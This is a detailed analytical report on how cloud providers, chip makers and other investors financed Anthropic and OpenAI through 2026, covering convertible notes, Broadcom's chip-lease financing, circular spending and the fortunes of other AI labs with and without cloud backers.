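The agreements limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12 per cent and Google's to 14.99 per cent. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps mainly benefit the investors rather than protect Anthropic's independence. They let an investor stay below a given level of ownership without giving up its claim to more shares. Any funding that the caps prevent from converting into shares remains as interest-free notes.

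Amazon first invested in Anthropic by buying $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. By the time of the offering, $6.2 billion of that principal had not been converted, because converting it would have taken Amazon over its cap. These notes convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, or roughly $3.37 per share. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion.

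Amazon chose not to waive the cap, so only some of the notes converted when Anthropic went public. The rest can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. After the offering Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares. That exceeds the 12 per cent cap unless the agreement uses a wider share count, such as one that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Without the cap, Amazon would have held 23.6 per cent.

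If notes remain unconverted when they fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash. Amazon can instead choose a set-off, deducting the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. For example, if a $1 billion note fell due when Amazon owed Anthropic $1.5 billion under those agreements, Amazon could pay $500 million and treat the note as repaid. Anthropic would lose $1 billion of expected income instead of having to repay $1 billion in cash, and Amazon would not have to wait alongside other creditors.

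That right of set-off would protect Amazon most if Anthropic's shares became almost worthless. At $83 a share, the notes still outstanding after the offering represented about $128 billion of shares but only about $5 billion of debt, so Amazon would have every reason to convert them, even if it had to waive the cap to do so. The loan is interest-free, but the right to convert it into shares compensates Amazon by giving it most of the benefit if Anthropic succeeds.

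The notes have also made Anthropic's accounts hard to read. At the end of September, Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. Including its preferred shares, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, up from the roughly $74 billion that Fortune (2026) reported from an April filing. Anthropic has to record increases in the notes' value as a charge against its results, which came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The charge involves no cash, so anyone using Anthropic's reported losses to judge how much outside funding it needs would have to remove it first.

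### Broadcom and the other chip companies

The largest financing agreement among the exhibits is with Broadcom, not one of the three cloud companies. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and leases equipment containing those chips to Anthropic. The five-year lease will cost about $125.2 billion. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes from Anthropic instead of cash.

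Instead of paying Broadcom all of its quarterly rent in cash, as in a normal lease, Anthropic can issue a note for part of it, which makes Broadcom its lender for that amount. Under the agreement, Broadcom cannot advance the money in cash, so Anthropic cannot spend it on salaries or on another company's chips. Interest runs at 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it as it falls due. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one.

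Broadcom's notes can convert into shares, as Amazon's can, but they cost Anthropic much more. Amazon bought its notes when Anthropic was small, charged no interest, and got the right to convert them at what turned out to be a very low price. Broadcom came in when Anthropic was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and asked for an interest rate closer to that of an ordinary risky loan. A full comparison isn't possible because Anthropic withheld several of the conversion prices from the exhibits.

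Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles as both supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, another Reuters piece, also reports that in a default, much of the remaining lease could become payable at once, while Anthropic's right to pay with notes would shrink. Like Google's right to defer funding, these terms make the credit harder to use when Anthropic most needs it.

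Broadcom's involvement complicates the claim that rivalry among cloud companies financed the labs. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, an analyst quoted by KSL, thought that Broadcom was following Nvidia, which has used its own balance sheet to help sell chips. If so, the rivalry behind the loan is between chip suppliers. The share sale that accompanied Anthropic's stock-market listing supports this view. Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the public price, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Google bought $10 billion and Microsoft $1 billion. The other $15 billion came from Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC, all of which make or design chips.

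These companies sell to AI developers, directly or through others, and more money for a developer can mean more orders. They therefore had a reason to fund Anthropic whether or not they needed a leading model to offer cloud customers. AMD's purchase, for instance, fulfilled part of a promise it had made in a July hardware supply agreement. Cloud companies also supply AI developers and have the same interest, so investing in their own customers does not by itself prove that they were competing for model partners.

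Anthropic's public offering raised about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the banks bought under their option, compared with $26 billion from the suppliers. The offering did not depend on the suppliers completing their purchase, and outside investors paid the same price as Google and Microsoft. This is strong evidence that Anthropic could have raised large sums without its cloud backers in November 2026.

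### OpenAI's side of the record

OpenAI has no public filings of its own, so its contracts are visible only in announcements and in its partners' financial statements. Its largest known commitment to Microsoft, Amazon or Google is a promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, made when it restructured in October 2025. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on a tracker of computing contracts, notes that most of OpenAI's commitments have no disclosed cancellation terms.

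The tracker marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and none of OpenAI's. This may make OpenAI look much freer to leave its suppliers than it is, because Anthropic had to describe its exit rights to investors and OpenAI has not had to. OpenAI's Azure contract could be as strict as Anthropic's contracts or much looser. The $250 billion figure for that contract is therefore a less reliable guide to what OpenAI must pay than the $121.3 billion figure is to what Anthropic owes Google.

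Microsoft's filing for the financial year to June 2026 shows that it received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion, about three months' worth at that rate. Over seven years, Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, about half the revenue it received from OpenAI in the latest year.

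That comparison makes the partnership look better for Microsoft than it may have been. It counts revenue without subtracting what Microsoft spends to buy and run the chips that OpenAI uses. The $24.1 billion also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's own revenue, which costs Microsoft very little to collect, and the article does not separate that share from the rest. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, said he would think better of Microsoft's AI business if more of the money came from services.

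In 2022 Nadella feared that Microsoft was depending on OpenAI's technology. The figures show that by 2026 it also depended on OpenAI as a customer. The article estimates that OpenAI supplied about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue. The estimate is rough because it divides the $24.1 billion by a total of about $34 billion that the article works out from growth rates. But if it is even approximately right, Microsoft would have lost most of its AI sales if OpenAI had failed or taken its business elsewhere.

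Amazon paid far more into OpenAI than Microsoft had. It announced a $50 billion investment in February 2026. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement so that OpenAI could offer its models on other companies' platforms. By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full $50 billion and owned about 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

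OpenAI had also become a large Amazon customer. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that total uses the $110 billion minimum for Anthropic, OpenAI's share is about $138 billion.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is stronger evidence of competition than Anthropic's prospectus. Amazon paid $50 billion for a small stake in the lab most closely tied to Microsoft, while it was already one of the main investors in that lab's chief competitor. It gained OpenAI as a customer and the prospect of selling OpenAI's models, both of which Microsoft had once kept largely to itself. This supports the claim that rivalry motivated the investments, but does little to show that rivalry increased the number of frontier labs, because OpenAI was in no danger of disappearing in 2026.

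### How much of an investment comes back

Critics object to circular spending, in which a cloud company's investment returns to it as revenue. They argue that the investment costs the company much less than it seems to and, separately, that the revenue does not reflect real demand. KSL calls Broadcom's deal with Anthropic a leading example of the "reciprocal spending" that worries sceptics on Wall Street.

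Simple arithmetic helps with the first. Suppose that a cloud company invests an amount I, and that the lab spends a share s of it on the company's cloud. Let m be the extra margin, meaning the part of each dollar of those sales that the company keeps as profit and would not otherwise have earned. The company's extra profit is then I × s × m, and its net outlay is:

I(1 − s·m)

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends 80 per cent of that on the company's cloud, the company receives $8 billion in revenue. At an incremental margin of 40 per cent, serving the lab costs $4.8 billion, so the company earns $3.2 billion and its net outlay is $6.8 billion. Subtracting the full $8 billion would put the outlay at only $2 billion, but would ignore the cost of chips, buildings and power. The $6.8 billion figure leaves out the value of the company's stake in the lab.

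The values in this example are assumptions, because no filing gives the real ones. AWS's overall operating margin provides a rough check on the assumed margin. It was about 39 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, based on the operating income of $17.77 billion and sales of $45.98 billion reported in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The margin on a large AI customer could be lower if the customer pays lower prices and needs more expensive machines, or higher if AWS needs few extra sales staff or engineers to serve it.

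When compute is scarce, an average margin is a particularly poor guide to how much extra profit an investment in a lab produces. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that customers were "gobbling up" capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If a lab had not rented the chips it used, another customer probably would have, and Amazon would have made about the same profit. In that case, the lab's spending still counts as revenue for Amazon, but the investment has produced no extra profit from cloud sales.

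If other customers in the example would have rented half of the lab's capacity at the same price, the extra margin falls from 40 per cent to 20 per cent and the net outlay rises to $8.4 billion. If they would have rented all of it, the extra margin is zero and the net outlay is the full $10 billion. If they would have paid $9 billion for capacity that the lab gets for $8 billion, the cloud company gives up $1 billion and its net outlay is $11 billion, which is more than it invested.

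The investment also earns the cloud company no extra margin if the lab would have bought from it anyway. But if Anthropic would otherwise have bought from Google, an investment that kept it at Amazon could bring Amazon sales it would have lost. The gain would be largest when Amazon had spare machines or wanted a big customer for its own chips. The Yicai article suggests that Anthropic's commitment to AWS would help Amazon use its in-house chips at scale.

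For the same reason, applying the formula to Anthropic's entire $110 billion commitment would be a mistake. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026, so s would be about 6. With a margin of 40 per cent, Amazon would appear to earn $44 billion on its $18 billion investment. That would be correct only if Anthropic would have bought nothing from Amazon without the investment. Most of the $110 billion will also have to come from sources other than Amazon, such as Anthropic's customers and other investors.

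This bears on the second criticism, that the demand is not real. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so money from customers could have covered only about half the bill. A year later the bill was 55 per cent of revenue. The circular account therefore describes Anthropic fairly well in early 2025, when investors' money must have paid for much of its compute, and less well in 2026, when its sales were enough to cover the bill.

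Even if the demand is real, the risk is concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for about 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts that AIStockWire counts. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that it felt like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. If either lab earned less than expected, the cloud companies that back it could lose part of the value of their stakes in the lab and part of their expected sales at the same time.

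When compute is scarce, a cloud company cannot justify investing in an AI lab by the sales it gets back, because it could have made similar sales without investing. It must have another motive, such as an expected rise in the value of its stake or an advantage over a competitor. By September 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than thirteen times what it had invested, which makes any profit from Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud look small. Amazon could not have known that in 2023, but neither the hope of such a gain nor Microsoft's projected return on OpenAI depended on having rivals.

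The shortage may end before the contracts do, in 2033 and 2036. If cloud companies one day have more chips than customers, the minimum payments Anthropic owes them would be money they could not have earned elsewhere, and the extra margin would be high again. But weak demand for AI could well be the cause of such a glut, and Anthropic would then find the bills hardest to pay just when its suppliers most needed the money.

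## How much of the labs' money came from cloud companies

By the middle of 2026, Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion and Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion. Whether the labs needed that money depends on how much others would have given them instead. The best clue is how much other investors gave them at the time. Cloud companies promised most of the money that each lab raised in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 they supplied about 15 per cent of the money Anthropic raised and a little over a third of what OpenAI raised.

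Press totals are often too high because they count money once when it is promised and again when it arrives. Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included roughly $15 billion that large cloud providers had committed earlier, Fortune (2026) reported, so adding the spring's promises to the May round counts that $15 billion twice. Investors may also put in less than they first discussed. Siegler notes that Nvidia originally talked of putting $100 billion into OpenAI and then invested $30 billion.

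### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's first investors were not cloud companies. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million round in 2021, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put about $500 million into the next round, announced in April 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the stake. The proceeds went to the estate rather than to Anthropic.

The rows below for 2025 and early 2026 come from Anthropic's announcements, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) collects. A dash means no separate sum is public.

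| Date | Three cloud companies | Chip makers | Everyone else | Promised or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | $124 million led by Tallinn | Paid |
| Apr 2022 | – | – | About $500 million from FTX | Paid |
| 2023 | Google, $550 million, then up to $2 billion; Amazon, up to $4 billion | – | $450 million led by Spark Capital | Amazon paid $1.25 billion that autumn |
| Nov 2024 | Amazon, $4 billion | – | – | Paid by the end of 2025 |
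| Jan 2025 | Google, $1 billion | – | – | Reported as invested |
| Mar 2025 | – | – | $3.5 billion led by Lightspeed | Paid |
| Sep 2025 | – | – | $13 billion led by ICONIQ | Paid |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft, up to $5 billion | Nvidia, up to $10 billion | – | Promised |
| Feb 2026 | Part of Microsoft's $5 billion | Part of Nvidia's $10 billion | At least $15 billion of a $30 billion round | Paid |
| May 2026 | $15 billion of earlier commitments | – | Up to $50 billion, including some chip makers | Paid |
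| Nov 2026 | Google, $10 billion; Microsoft, $1 billion | $15 billion | $91.6 billion | Paid |

Anthropic named only Amazon's $5 billion among the cloud commitments in the May round. The other $10 billion was probably Google's, because Google had bought about that much stock under its March agreement and had drawn on nothing else by the end of June. Amazon bought $10 billion of shares that spring in two equal purchases, so at least some of its money may not be part of the $65 billion round. This uncertainty hardly changes the proportions. Anthropic (2026) named the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia as the round's leaders.

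Six months later, Anthropic raised more in its public offering than it had in any private round. The offering raised $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that before fees, and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft had together paid the company at most about $48 billion since 2023, including what Google and Microsoft bought that month.

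Little of the cloud companies' money in November was new. Google's $10 billion and the chip maker AMD's $2.5 billion, together nearly half of the $26 billion that suppliers paid, counted against financing the two companies had already promised. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the payments still helped Anthropic, because it no longer had to meet the conditions attached to the money.

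Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, a third above the $83 offer price, and closed the next day at $88.91. Since other buyers were willing to pay more than the offer price, Anthropic could probably have sold them the shares that Google and Microsoft bought.

### OpenAI's investors

Microsoft provided nearly all the money invested in OpenAI before 2023. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, invested the most in 2025, and Amazon did in 2026.

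| Date | Three cloud companies | Chip makers | Everyone else | Promised or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft, $1 billion | – | About $175 million | Promised |
| 2021 | Microsoft, up to $2 billion | – | – | Promised |
| Jan 2023 | Microsoft, $10 billion | – | – | Promised, mostly as cloud credit |
| Oct 2024 | – | Nvidia, a reported $100 million | Most of a $6.6 billion round | Paid |
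| Mar 2025 | – | – | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank | Promised, with most of it paid that year |
| Feb 2026 | Amazon, $50 billion | Nvidia, $30 billion | SoftBank, $30 billion; others, about $12 billion | $110 billion paid by October |
| Nov 2026 | – | – | $15 billion | Reported as raised |

OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its 2026 funding round in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The three large investors, Nvidia, SoftBank and Amazon, had paid in full by 2 October. Their payments made up about 90 per cent of the $122 billion round, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

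OpenAI then raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). A few days earlier, the press expected a group from the United Arab Emirates to be the largest investor, with several billion dollars, according to 界面's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* (2026), which names no cloud company among the investors.

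SoftBank has now invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI, roughly as much as Microsoft and Amazon together, though some of that may have gone to employees selling their shares rather than to the company. SoftBank holds about 13 per cent of OpenAI, while Microsoft paid less than a fifth as much for the roughly 27 per cent it held after the 2025 restructuring. Early investors got far more of the company for their money because OpenAI was small and might have failed, so adding up dollars across the years understates Microsoft's contribution.

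### The cloud share by period

The first two rows of the next table show investments when they were promised, because payments by year are not public for every deal. The last two rows show money when it arrived, except that Amazon's $4 billion promise of November 2024 is counted in 2024.

| Period | Cloud share of money invested in OpenAI | Cloud share of money invested in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
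| Before 2023 | About 95% | None known |
| 2023 to 2024 | About 60% | 77% to 96% |
| 2025 | Very small | About 6% |
| 2026 | About 36% | 14% to 17% |

OpenAI's first figure excludes the donations that funded it as a non-profit. Its second would be higher if it included whatever Microsoft put into the 2024 round. Anthropic's range for 2023 and 2024 is wide because smaller investors are hard to trace. The known outside round was $450 million, but PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment, put Anthropic's total fundraising before its share offering at $126.8 billion. Subtracting the deals in the table from that total leaves room for roughly $3 billion more from other investors in those two years. If Amazon paid all of its second $4 billion in 2025, the cloud companies' share of Anthropic's money for that year rises to 23 per cent.

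Cloud companies paid Anthropic more than $30 billion in 2026, about three times what they had promised in 2023 and 2024, but their share of its funding fell because money from other investors grew much faster. Their share of OpenAI's funding fell almost to zero in 2025, when SoftBank was funding it, and rose again in 2026 because Amazon wanted a stake, even though OpenAI by then had other investors.

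### Computing from SpaceX and Oracle

A lab with money still needs someone to rent it machines, and until about 2025 that usually meant one of the three cloud companies.

| Period | OpenAI's main suppliers | Anthropic's main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Amazon, then mainly Microsoft | No contract values public |
| 2023 to 2024 | Microsoft, with some Oracle capacity from mid-2024 | Google and Amazon |
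| 2025 | Oracle, a reported $300 billion; Microsoft, $250 billion; Amazon, $38 billion | Fluidstack, $50 billion; Microsoft, $30 billion; Google, up to a million TPUs |
| 2026 | Amazon's contracts grow to about $138 billion | Broadcom, $125.2 billion; Google, $121.3 billion; SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion; Amazon, $110 billion; Microsoft, $47.2 billion |

These sums mix minimum payments, ceilings and leases of different lengths, so their ratios are only a rough guide to who supplies the most.

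Oracle sells business software and runs a smaller cloud than Microsoft, Amazon or Google. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI and SoftBank in Stargate, a plan to build data centres across the United States. At the same time, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity. That September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, which would make the contract larger than OpenAI's later commitment to Microsoft. Oracle has no frontier model of its own, so it could win OpenAI as a customer without helping a competitor.

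Anthropic's alternative supplier was a competitor. xAI had built two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, to train its Grok models, and it later merged with SpaceX. By June 2026 SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic capacity on about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, and the two companies then expanded the deal. Zinner puts the total at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $2.9 billion a month combined.

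The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel each agreement on 90 days' notice once its fixed period ends, in January or March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion from the start of December. SpaceX could also cancel and take its chips back to train Grok, which makes it a less secure supplier than Google or Amazon.

Flexible compute contracts also cost more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. The company named this spending as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter. A lab with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can absorb that expense, but Anthropic could not have done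 so in 2023. xAI, which Musk founded that year, also did not yet have its Colossus supercomputer to rent out.

Financial firms have become another source of money. Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment. Lenders would then be funding what only a cloud company could have funded a few years earlier. The chips would still be Google's design, however, and Broadcom's lease also covers TPUs. Anthropic has therefore reduced its reliance on leasing from Google more than its reliance on Google's hardware.

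### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Cloud companies may have helped Anthropic as much by bringing in customers as by investing. Marketplaces supplied 11 per cent of its revenue in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share was 48 per cent in the first half of 2026 and 44 per cent over the first nine months, which implies about 40 per cent in the third quarter.

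Marketplaces brought Anthropic about $14.6 billion in those nine months, while cloud companies invested $20 billion to $25 billion in it. This revenue has advantages over investment because Anthropic does not give up shares for it or have to repay it, although the marketplaces take a fee before passing on the proceeds.

Many of these customers would have bought Claude directly if Bedrock and Vertex AI had not offered it, so not all of these sales count as help from the cloud companies. Some customers had probably chosen Claude before they chose how to pay. A marketplace mostly saves a company the trouble of approving a new supplier, because the purchase goes on its existing cloud bill. This helps a lab most when large companies have barely heard of it, as with Anthropic in 2023, but marketplaces supplied little of Anthropic's revenue then. Their share grew most between 2023 and 2025, as Anthropic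 was trying to win business customers from OpenAI.

A cloud company can also sell a lab's models without owning part of the lab. Amazon and Google might have listed Claude without investing in Anthropic, because their customers wanted it. Marketplace sales are therefore better evidence that Anthropic benefited from several cloud companies competing for customers than that it needed any of them as an investor. OpenAI relied less on marketplace sales, because ChatGPT gave it hundreds of millions of users and its contract with Microsoft largely kept its models off other clouds until April 2026.

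### Whether anyone else would have paid

The argument that Anthropic needed cloud companies' money is based on its fundraising in 2023 and 2024. Amazon first promised up to $4 billion, almost nine times the size of the entire round led by Spark Capital. The largest earlier investment from anyone other than a cloud company had come from FTX, whose founder was later convicted of defrauding its customers. No ordinary investor is known to have offered Anthropic a billion dollars in those years.

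By September 2025 the position had reversed. ICONIQ's round raised $13 billion for Anthropic, more than Amazon had lent it in two years. In the meantime, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion. Other investors therefore became willing to put in as much as the cloud companies between late 2024 and autumn 2025, the same period in which OpenAI made its deal with SoftBank.

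Anthropic used up less money than its funding totals suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He also put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. On these figures, Anthropic had consumed about $10 billion of investors' money by mid-2026, down from a peak of about $14 billion around the end of 2025. PitchBook's total for the money Anthropic had raised is lower than the $131 billion it still had.

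Investors other than the cloud companies had put in at least $17.5 billion by the end of 2025, enough to cover all of that, but nearly all of their money came after February 2025. By the end of 2024 they are known to have supplied little more than $1 billion, or perhaps $4 billion if PitchBook's total is right. According to Amodei, one training run cost close to $1 billion in 2024, so without the cloud companies Anthropic would have had to train smaller or fewer models. For a period of about two years, this supports the weaker form of the necessity claim, that Anthropic would probably have fallen behind. It is weak evidence that Anthropic would have closed.

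Even for those two years, the accounts don't show why other investors contributed so little. They may have been unwilling to invest more, or Anthropic may never have asked them to. Amazon was lending at no interest, and a lab with that offer has little need to look for $4 billion elsewhere.

It is also hard to say whether later investors put money in only because cloud companies had done so first. Siegler's example, the $30 billion round of February 2026, fits that pattern, since Microsoft and Nvidia had committed money three months earlier and the round included part of it. The $13 billion round of September 2025 doesn't fit, because no cloud company is known to have made Anthropic a new commitment between January and the round, and the valuation had tripled since March. SoftBank likewise made its largest commitments to OpenAI while Microsoft was adding little.

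Those rounds make it unlikely that investors were simply copying the cloud companies' judgement. They could see Anthropic's revenue for themselves. But that revenue came from models trained on Amazon's and Google's machines, and nearly half of it in 2025 passed through cloud marketplaces. Investors deciding whether to join in September 2025 also knew that Anthropic had suppliers who would keep delivering compute. In that sense, they relied on the cloud companies' earlier support, and funding records cannot show how many later investors would have backed a lab that had a tenth of the money in 2023 and 2024.

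## Labs with and without a cloud backer

Several labs of Anthropic's generation had far less cloud money than Anthropic did in 2023 and 2024, and a few had none. Their histories are the closest thing to a test of the financing claim. A cloud backer was not necessary if any lab reached the frontier without one, and not enough if any lab that had one dropped out.

| Lab | Backer | Type of support | Outcome | Standing in late 2026 |
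|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, later SoftBank and Amazon | Cash, cloud credit, compute | Independent company | At the frontier |
| Anthropic | Google and Amazon, later Microsoft | Cash, compute, marketplace sales | Listed on the stock market | At the frontier |
| Inflection | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Cash and a line of credit | Microsoft hired almost all its staff in 2024 | Small consumer AI company |
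| Adept | Venture firms and Microsoft | Cash and a commercial agreement | Amazon hired its leaders in 2024 | Out of the race |
| Character.AI | Venture firms, with Google as supplier | Cash, rented chips | Google hired its founders in 2024 | Runs a chatbot app |
| Mistral | Venture firms and ASML, with a small Microsoft stake | Mostly cash | Independent | Below the frontier |
| Cohere | Venture firms, Nvidia, Oracle and reportedly Google | Cash, rented chips | Independent, sells to businesses | Below the frontier |
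| Safe Superintelligence | Venture firms and reportedly Google | Cash, rented chips | Independent | Absent from 2026 counts of leading labs |
| Thinking Machines | Venture firms and chip makers | Cash | Lost several founders to larger labs | Absent from 2026 counts of leading labs |
| xAI | Elon Musk and private investors | Cash, its own data centres | Became part of SpaceX | Near the frontier |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Cash and chips | Leading maker of open models | Near the frontier |
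| Meta's lab | Meta | The parent's profits and chips | In-house from the start | Trying to catch up |

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Inflection makes the best comparison with Anthropic because by June 2023 the two labs had raised similar sums and each had a cloud company among its investors. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member. By June 2023 it had raised about $1.5 billion, most of it in a single round that included Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic had raised about $1.6 billion by then, if all of Google's first $550 million had arrived.

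Inflection could also build good models, but few people used them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) read the company's internal documents and interviewed its rivals and potential customers. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Inflection's free chatbot, Pi, was about as accurate as many competitors but could not hold on to a growing audience. Pi had under 5 per cent of British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, while Microsoft's and OpenAI's chatbots had more than half. Those figures exclude mobile apps. Businesses that tried Inflection's models also gave the CMA no reason to prefer them. Anthropic was selling to businesses in the same period, and its revenue grew quickly.

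In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. It paid about $650 million, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024), and Inflection used the fee to give some investors one and a half times their money back. About $30 million of the total was for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to press reports collected in Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*.

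Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) describes how what remained of Inflection limited free use of its Pi chatbot and looked for business customers. A year later, the company was pursuing practical office uses more than superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025).

Adept's founders had worked at OpenAI and Google and wanted to build AI that could operate any business software. They raised more than $400 million, some of it from Microsoft, but struggled to win large customers. In June 2024 Amazon hired chief executive David Luan, four other co-founders and some of the team, and licensed Adept's models and some of its data. About 20 people stayed at Adept, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*.

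Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. The company rented Google's chips, but Google is not known to have owned shares in it. In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's models and rehired both founders with some of their researchers. Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, and Character.AI began to rely more on other companies' models.

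Only Inflection lost its team to its own cloud investor. Microsoft had invested in Adept, but Amazon hired Adept's leaders. Ten days before Amazon's announcement, Garfinkle and Goldman (2024) reported in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* that Adept had signed preliminary terms with Microsoft, though Microsoft denied wanting to buy the company. If their sources were right, two rival cloud companies wanted Adept at the same time, and the result was one fewer lab. The financing claim assumes that a cloud company short of good models will pay an outside lab to make them, but it can also hire the people who make them.

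Adept's explanation supports the idea that labs needed very large sums. The company said that continuing with its original plan would have meant spending a lot of attention on raising money for its models. Microsoft's investment had not solved that problem, because it made up only part of the $400 million. Adept might have lasted longer with as much funding as Anthropic, but it is hard to see why a cloud company would have offered that much to a lab with so few customers.

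The people who left kept building models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Suleyman's division at Microsoft developed its own, and that by June 2026 a revised contract had left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. The licence-and-hire deals therefore reduced the number of independent labs more than the number of teams training large models. They may even have encouraged investors to fund new labs, since Inflection's backers made a profit even though the company's main product had failed.

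### xAI, DeepSeek and Meta

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, announced rounds of $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, mainly from venture firms, asset managers and Gulf investors, with Nvidia and AMD joining the second. It rented servers from Oracle while it built its own data centres in Memphis, and by early 2025 its Grok models were competing with the best.

Those two rounds weaken the argument that only cloud companies would pay for a frontier lab in 2023 and 2024. xAI raised that $12 billion with very little revenue. Musk's fame and wealth surely helped, and investors may have been backing him more than the lab. Even so, by May 2024 cloud companies were no longer the only investors willing to write such cheques, at least for one founder.

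SpaceX leased xAI's Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, with chips equal to roughly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Google rents from SpaceX too. So does Reflection AI, a young American developer of open models, which pays $150 million a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). A new lab can therefore rent many chips without going to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The leases also suggest that xAI had more chips than it could profitably use, in a year when Anthropic could not get enough.

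DeepSeek is the clearest case of a lab that reached the frontier without a cloud backer. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for trading and research before the United States restricted their export to China. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the base model for its R1 reasoning model, cost about $5.6 million. That figure is the rental value of the chips and excludes earlier experiments, salaries and hardware purchases.

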